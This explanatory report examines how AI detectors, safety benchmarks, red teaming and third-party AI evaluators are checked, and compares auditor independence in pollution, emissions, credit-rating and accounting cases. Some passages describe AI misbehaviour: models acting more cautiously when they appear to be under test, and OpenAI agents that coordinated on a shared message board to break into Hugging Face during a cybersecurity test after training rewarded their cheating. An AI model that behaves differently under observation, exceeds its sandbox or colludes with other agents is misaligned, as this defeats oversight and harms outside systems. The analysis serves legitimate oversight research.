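The first row supports the vendors' advertised false-positive rates of under 1 per cent. The second row may not contain any errors, since some recent authors probably used AI. But the last two rows suggest that a student who openly uses AI to polish an essay is more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write it and then hides it. Karr and colleagues' instructions allowed more than grammar corrections, so some universities would object to the polishing too.

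Jabarian and Imas had found in 2025 that Pangram withstood a different humanizer. Makers of detectors and humanizers keep updating their products, so neither result is likely to last. Detectors also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classed as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI. Error rates also depend on which results the buyer counts as AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers included "mixed" and less confident results.

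Even a perfect detector would reveal only whether AI had shaped the wording. A university wants to know whether the student did the thinking, and Karr and colleagues point out that detector scores cannot show this. Similarly, a shopping website wants reviews from people who bought the product, but a real customer may ask AI to write one.

### Deepfake detectors

Tests of deepfake detectors show much larger differences between products. In September 2025, *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial tools on political images that had circulated on social media. Reality Defender, which had asked the Senate for compulsory detection the year before, classified 93.5 per cent of them correctly. Four of the other tools scored below 65 per cent. Several companies in the market advertised accuracy above 98 or 99 per cent, though Lin and colleagues do not say whether these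 companies made the low-scoring tools.

Most of the images were fake, so a program that labelled every image fake would have scored 86 per cent. Only four of the nine tools did better. On videos, the same approach would have scored 82 per cent, and none of the three tools that accepted videos matched it. One of them, made by Hive, missed 66 per cent of the fakes. Commercial detectors had also fallen short in an earlier test on fakes from 2024, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), in which none reached 90 per cent.

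Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to the rate of false alarms. Lin and colleagues' figures imply that Reality Defender wrongly flagged about four of the 32 real images, or one in eight. Thirty-two images are too few for a reliable estimate, and people had already accused some of them of being fake, which may make them unusually hard to classify. But a platform where fakes are rare would need to know the false alarm rate much more precisely before it removed anything automatically.

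Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, chose 100 images to be difficult, such as real photographs with one small AI edit.

| Tool | Accuracy | Share of 79 fakes missed | Real images wrongly flagged, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 96% | 1% | 3 |
| Reality Defender | 85% | 16% | 2 |
| TruthScan | 49% | 65% | 0 |
| Hive | 45% | 70% | 0 |
| Sightengine | 41% | 75% | 0 |
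| Calling every image fake | 79% | 0% | 21 |

The three tools with the lowest accuracy raised no false alarms. A newspaper about to accuse someone of faking a photograph might reasonably prefer one of them, while a bank looking for forged identity pictures would not. Some of the difference comes from the vendors' choice of threshold. TruthScan gave a fake a higher score than a real image in 92 per cent of comparisons, so a lower threshold would have caught many more fakes. But most buyers do not have the known fakes they would need to find a better threshold. The test used only 100 images and a single run, so the ranking could easily change.

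Harm in politics often does not depend on AI. Lin and colleagues note that ordinary editing can mislead people just as well, and a genuine photograph can carry a false caption. A deepfake detector could correctly pass both. If a platform labels the fakes it finds, users may also trust unlabeled misleading posts more.

### The case against Workado

In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as 98 per cent accurate when independent testing had found 53 per cent accuracy on general-purpose writing. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy, but the detector's model had been trained or adjusted only for academic writing. An accuracy figure based on academic writing may be of little use to someone checking marketing copy.

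The coin-toss comparison is uncertain because neither the announcement nor the analysis gives the rate at which the detector flagged human writing. The analysis gives the detector's accuracy on AI-generated text as 53 per cent, which would mean that it missed 47 per cent of that text. If it also flagged 5 per cent of human writing, it was poor but much better than guessing, whereas if it flagged half, it was almost useless.

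Workado settled, and the final order is dated 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. For 20 years, the company may make claims about how well its text, image or video detectors work only if it has reliable evidence, and it must describe that evidence on its website. The order sets no minimum accuracy and binds only Workado, but it gives other vendors a reason to test before they advertise. The FTC argued that misleading claims make it harder for honest vendors to find customers, so those vendors should welcome this.

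### What safety benchmarks measure

Model tests are harder to check than detectors, because people can disagree about the right answer. When a rule relies on such a test, it matters whether the test measures what its name suggests, whether models with good scores cause fewer incidents, and whether anyone acts on a bad score.

Many tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from research conferences. Most papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

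Some safety benchmarks may mostly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this by combining chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighted to separate the models as much as possible. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' safety ranking and their capability ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

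MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were common tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. Their scores had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with general capability, while ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its better score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

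The correlation with capability undermines the claim that a better score shows special effort on safety. The benchmarks still have some value, because a more capable model may misunderstand fewer instructions and cause fewer accidents. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also give higher scores to answers that people tend to prefer, so some overlap with capability is unsurprising.

Later work found that the overlap depends on the scoring. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of agents' actions and identify the unsafe ones. Models with more general knowledge did better when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records (a correlation of 0.71), but knowledge was only weakly related to how often they recognised the safe records (0.16).

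R-Judge's official score, called F1, combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of unsafe records caught. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A program that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69 on R-Judge, because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

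The choice of test can also reverse the ranking. Of the 18 models that completed three of the tests, Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4 per cent of the safe records as safe, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm's score reflects how much of a task the agent completes, so a model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses, even though a more capable successor might succeed. Both tests could be useful, but a law that requires a "safety evaluation" without naming the behaviour to be tested would let a developer choose the test on which its model scores better.

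### Whether good scores mean fewer incidents

These benchmark studies do not compare models' scores before release with the harm people suffered afterwards, which would be the most useful evidence. Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores agreed fairly well with scores on a separate test that used tricks to get forbidden answers out of models. Both tests count harmful responses, so this shows that one laboratory test can predict another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance.

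Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and suggest some reasons. They found that 81 per cent looked only for known risks, and 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harm. Yu and colleagues propose a correction for how often people make each kind of request:

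expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests of that kind

They give figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm, a topic that made up 0.05 per cent of real requests in a large sample of conversations. By the formula, it would answer about 11 self-harm requests in every million requests of all kinds. It refused 84.8 per cent of test requests for sexual content, but such requests made up 5.9 per cent of the sample, so it would answer about 9,000 per million. Answers with sexual content would therefore be about 800 times as common as answers about self-harm, although the refusal rates look fairly similar. The formula leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than thousands with sexual content.

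Models may also behave differently when someone tests them. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) describes an experiment in which the non-profit Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI labs. Some older models mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones did not, which makes the behaviour harder to notice.

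Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that assessors should sample how models behave when nothing indicates a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling does not help to anticipate new problems. Assessors probably need both sampling and deliberate tests, since sampling shows how a model behaves now and tests can reveal dangers that nobody has encountered.

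### What red teaming leaves undefined

Red teaming should find some of the unfamiliar risks that benchmarks miss, but a requirement to do it can mean very little. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six published exercises. Some tested for threats to national security, and others for anything "harmful". Temporary workers with limited time sometimes repeated an attack they knew would work instead of trying harder ones, so an exercise can report many flaws after testing only a few kinds of attack.

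Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on which attackers red teams should imitate, what counts as success or how much to publish. They recommend settling these questions, as well as who must fix any flaws and how to check the repairs. They argue that without such details, treating red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures regulators more than it protects people.

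Two later papers criticise what red teams choose to attack. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), red teams often concentrate on the AI model and overlook easier ways for an attacker to reach the same goal. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that they pay too little attention to how a model works within a product and affects the people around it. For example, a team might test whether it can get a bank's chatbot to insult someone but never check whether the chatbot would send a customer's records to a stranger.

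Red teaming can still prevent harm without a theory behind it, for example when testers find that a chatbot reveals private data and the developer fixes the flaw before release. To verify this, outsiders would need to see the flaw, the fix and a second test on the released version. Feffer and colleagues found published examples of specific harmful behaviour for only half of the exercises they studied. In some cases, there were good security reasons to withhold them. Developers may therefore have fixed many serious flaws that the public doesn't know about.

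Computer security offers better public evidence. Every card-security scanner in Rahaman and colleagues' experiment required a fix for a database without a password, and none of the 1,203 real shops they checked had that flaw. St James's Place reported about 80 per cent fewer security incidents after it required its partner firms to have Cyber Essentials Plus certification. Other improvements may explain part of both results. But both tests looked for specific faults with known fixes, and a company could not pass without fixing them. New York's hiring audits don't require a fix, so an employer may publish a bad impact ratio and keep using the tool.

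### Whether assessors can keep pace

Assessors of the most advanced models have to develop their methods while the models change. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Krywko reports that there is no standard for a rigorous audit of these models, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that outside evaluators confirm whether companies are slowing their progress. A benchmark of harmful answers would not help with this new task.

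Access to information may not be enough. Chiodo argued that an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as an auditor with no documents, and mainly needs to question the staff. He also thought an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. An auditor has an interest in recommending large audits, but the argument is plausible, since someone who can test a chatbot for dangerous answers may not be able to tell whether the company's training records are complete.

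But Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also runs a consultancy, said that placing auditors among a company's employees was a recipe for "cultural capture". These are experts' opinions, and nobody has measured how quickly assessors are falling behind. Published research does lag behind new models, though. Wang and colleagues' July 2026 study tested models released in 2024 and 2025, which developers had already replaced with more capable ones.

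### Who wants a yes or no

Vendors' interest in sales is a good explanation for exaggerated numbers, such as Workado's 98 per cent, but a weaker one for the demand for a simple answer. All nine image detectors that Lin and colleagues tested gave a probability, and three gave no verdict. Pangram and GPTZero have a "mixed" category. The buyer usually has to turn these results into a decision, such as whether to accuse a student or remove a video.

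Researchers also prefer simple scores, which make models easy to compare. Most safety benchmarks use pass-or-fail rates, even though the people who publish them usually have no audits to sell. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review for the European Commission's research centre that lists misaligned incentives and gaming among the problems of AI benchmarks. These problems can affect academics and developers as much as assessors.

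Courts have to rule for one side or the other, but American discrimination cases show that they don't need a test that decides the case. Regulators with few staff have a stronger reason to want a pass mark, because it takes little work to enforce. A pass mark can also protect the public, since it obliges a company to act on a bad result.

Most of the pressure for yes-or-no products therefore seems to come from the people who use the results. The evidence for this is indirect, since no study has separated their influence from that of vendors. Vendors have more control over which number they offer and what material they test it on. If a public laboratory replaced every vendor, universities would still have to decide which students to accuse, but they might get an error rate for polished student essays instead of one for untouched human writing.

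Jabarian and Imas suggest that the buyer decide what share of honest writers it is willing to accuse, say 0.5 per cent, and then set the detector's threshold to stay below that. This keeps the detector's simple answer without hiding its errors. In their test, only Pangram could meet this limit and still catch nearly all the AI text. A regulator could apply the same test to any detector whose use it requires, using the kind of material and the base rate that the buyer will face.

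## Whether payment by the client changes the findings

Even a sound test can fail to protect people if the tester has a reason to misreport the result. Critics of the client-pays model expect such misreporting to be common. There is almost no evidence either way from AI, but economists have studied the question in pollution control, vehicle testing and credit ratings. American accountants also spent years arguing over rules meant to prevent misreporting.

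### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The rules included safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

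In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants and randomly assigned each one an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

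The other plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. Towards the end, the colleges re-checked some of these plants too, without warning the auditors that they might.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Random assignment, pooled pay and re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
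| Dust readings that re-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. A reading in that range makes a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for dust, while the re-checks found 59 per cent over it. The new arrangement removed most of the false reporting, though the 39 per cent shows that some continued.

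Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the measurable drop was in water pollution. It came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. About a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity as a penalty at least once in the year before the experiment. The size of the drop depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants. Capping those readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think they were genuine.

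### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the new scheme got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Duflo and colleagues think each change depends on the others to work. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses which one to use, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If an outsider chooses the auditor but nobody re-checks the audit, the plant can bribe the auditor. And if the fee is too low to cover the measurements, an honest auditor cannot afford to take them.

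There is suggestive evidence about two parts of the scheme, the pay for accuracy and the re-checks, although none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution at the plants in the scheme had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the pay for accuracy began. At plants that still chose and paid their auditors, an audit firm also reported more accurately after a re-check at one of its clients. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it matters for places like Illinois, which lets developers choose their auditors. A state could pay for surprise re-checks without first setting up a fund to replace the client's fee.

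The pool was money raised for the study, so the plants got their audits free. Developers might fight a fund they had to pay into. Two years is also a short time for a plant and an assigned auditor to work out a way to cheat.

A re-check works only if a second person can measure the same thing again. The colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods. Someone with the employer's records could likewise re-check the impact ratio in a New York hiring audit. It would be much harder to re-check an evaluator's judgment that a developer had good reasons for accepting a risk.

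The Gujarat dust readings also suggest a simple test for New York's published audits. If auditors were skewing their results to suit clients, impact ratios might cluster just above 0.8, the usual warning level. Clustering would not prove skewing, because developers may adjust their software to score just above that level, and in Gujarat re-checks were needed to rule out the innocent explanation. The 18 reports that Wright and colleagues found are too few for this test.

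### Motorists and bond issuers

Car owners, like factory owners, want to pass inspection. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The state capped the price of a test, so leniency was one of the few ways to compete. The study inferred leniency from pass rates because it had no second test of each car, which makes its evidence weaker than Gujarat's. But it covers far more tests, and it bears directly on the hope that competition between AI verifiers will raise standards. Competition seems to have lowered standards in this market, because customers chose the inspector and gained nothing from a strict one.

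Credit ratings are a rare case in which the payer changed and little else did. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged only investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The rise was in bonds likely to bring larger fees or of lower quality, where S&P had the most to gain from generous ratings. This is probably the best evidence that who pays matters by itself, separately from re-checks or random assignment, although it concerns only one switch by one company.

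Later studies of credit ratings support the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one agency whose internal monitoring staff judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-side staff did. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies' ratings rose and predicted defaults less well.

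### The accountants' fight over consulting

In June 2000 the SEC proposed to stop auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, including the design of financial computer systems. By then consulting brought in about half of the large firms' income. An auditor who expected to sell a client a computer system risked losing that sale as well as the audit fee in a dispute over the client's accounts.

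Arthur Andersen, Deloitte & Touche, KPMG and the AICPA fought the SEC's proposal to limit consulting by auditors. They argued that consulting helped auditors understand a business, and that the SEC could not point to audits that had failed because of it. Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers were more willing to accept limits. Ernst & Young had just sold its consulting business and PricewaterhouseCoopers was trying to sell its own, so the firms' positions closely matched their commercial interests. Members of Congress supported the opponents, and the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, later recalled threats to the agency's budget.

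In its final rule, in November 2000, the SEC gave way on the main point and let auditors go on designing clients' computer systems under certain conditions. The rule also required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for other work. The disclosures soon showed that Enron, which would go bankrupt in December 2001, had paid Andersen $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other services.

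This is the clearest precedent for assessors shaping the rules on their own independence, because the firms opposed a published draft under their own names and the regulator then removed what they had objected to. For California's audit laws, the evidence of influence is mostly the order of events.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 banned most of the services that the SEC had tried to restrict. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors and required the partner in charge of an audit to rotate off after five years. Under the Act, members of an audit team had to wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client. California's AB 1405 originally included a similar waiting period, but a later version dropped it.

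Under the Act, companies still paid their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. When the new oversight board, the PCAOB, raised it again in 2011, the large firms opposed it, the House of Representatives voted to forbid it, and the board dropped it. The Act also required auditors to report on large companies' internal controls, which gave the firms a new service to sell. Although the law was written to punish a failure of auditing, it increased demand for audits, much as Power's account of the audit society would predict.

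### What the reforms achieved and cost

Researchers still disagree about whether consulting corrupted audits. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined companies in financial trouble and found that auditors with larger consulting fees were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. Both findings could be right, because a public warning is harder to soften than an accounting estimate.

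Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Act in *SOX after Ten Years*. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the evidence that the Act caused this was weak. The direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on smaller companies, though they declined over time. A 2009 SEC study estimated that complying with the controls requirement cost companies an average of about $2.9 million a year before the agency simplified the rules and about $2.3 million afterwards.

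The evidence for inspecting auditors is better. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms that worked for companies listed in America, which created a natural comparison group. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings about failing clients and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Since clients paid both groups, this suggests, like the re-checks in Gujarat, that checking the assessor can offset part of the harm from client payment.

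### What a certifier is obliged to check

An honest certifier can still miss a fraud if its duties are too narrow, as happened with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, which certified PIP's quality system. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or tested an implant. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

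Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV and argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

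The case does not show that client payment made TÜV less curious, though it may have. The same eight announced visits would probably have had the same result if a neutral fund had paid for them. The EU changed the rules for inspections rather than who pays for them. Its 2017 law on medical devices requires a surprise visit at least once every five years. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits but not surprise ones, although a company can replace a model before an announced audit more easily than a factory can hide barrels of silicone.

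### How AI evaluators pay their way

Outside evaluation of advanced models is still a small field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Developers had done 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some took money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments supplied most of the disclosed funding, so an evaluator that takes no fees from developers may still depend heavily on a few funders.

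METR relies mainly on donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from most staff at AI labs, provided that these made up less than half its funding, but METR now refuses such donations. Barnes also explained that money matters so much to a group like METR because it has to compete with the labs' salaries for researchers who could work there.

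AVERI, which campaigns for outside audits, takes no cash from leading developers or their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It accepts free credits to use models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its policy covers developers but not the assurance industry, and Fortune reported that AVERI takes money from the certifier AIUC. AVERI also endorsed the Illinois audit bill. AIUC's funding gives AVERI no reason to treat Google leniently, but a critic could ask whether it affects which laws AVERI supports.

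Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks clients to pay market rates, on the grounds that evaluators deserve fair pay. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluations.

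Two months later, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its non-profit structure, had raised money from investors, and would build software for monitoring AI agents, starting with customers at the frontier of developing or using them. A developer could therefore buy both an evaluation and a product from Apollo. Apollo keeps the product team separate from research and has reserved board seats for directors who may put its mission first. Still, the arrangement looks like an early form of the problem the SEC tried to address in 2000, and no American rule yet limits it for evaluators. Apollo also writes that it wants to "build out and shape this market".

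### Dependence without fees

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a reposted news item, the investigators used a model from the same family as those in the attack.

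Free credits are a weaker incentive than a fee, since METR cannot pay salaries with them. But few donors would give $400,000 for a single investigation, and OpenAI also had to supply the transcripts and allow unusually heavy use of its models. Next time, OpenAI could refuse to provide the credits, the transcripts or that level of access.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It suggested changes, and METR responded by making corrections and editing the report's emphasis and tone. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, the question that bore most directly on OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI wrote about this itself on the same day and, according to MINT Research, admitted that training had reinforced the agents' cheating. The public therefore had only the company's account of how training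 had contributed.

METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its conclusions, which were critical. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had shared a message board, and that some 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

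Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers control the terms whether they pay evaluators or only invite them. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, says its members decide when and how deeply to involve outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues name four private evaluators as examples of specialists in this field. There are so few developers to study that losing access to one would hurt any of these evaluators. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem (2026)*, evaluators have proposed minimum conditions to protect themselves, covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal.

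Test design can remove some of this dependence. In a trial that AVERI and Google published in August 2026, AVERI tested a small Gemini model inside a sealed computing system. The system hid the questions from Google, so Google could not train the model on them, and it hid the model's inner workings from AVERI. The protection was incomplete, because some of the code was not open to inspection and Google's own services helped to verify the system. AVERI charged nothing, but Google received the results in confidence and nobody published a safety score, so outsiders learned that the method worked but not how safe the model was.

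### No proof in AI, and no test yet

Nobody has shown that an evaluator of advanced AI models changed a finding to please a developer. METR's admission comes closest, but it concerns how a report was drafted and redacted, and METR defends the report's conclusions. The unproved accusations against Delve concern reports on ordinary computer security.

The lack of proof that client payment changes AI evaluators' findings is not very reassuring, because nobody has run a study that could detect it. Before Duflo and colleagues re-checked the readings, Gujarat's audits also appeared to show that most plants obeyed the law. An equivalent study in AI would assign some evaluators at random, let developers choose the rest, and have a second team repeat the tests.

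For the most advanced models this would be slow. If each audit gave one yes-or-no result, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as Gujarat's would require about 75 audits, half under each arrangement. If the Illinois law covered ten developers, it would take more than seven years to produce that many. Hiring software would be a better place to start, because thousands of employers use it, a second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio in an afternoon, and New York City could order the re-checks without changing who pays.
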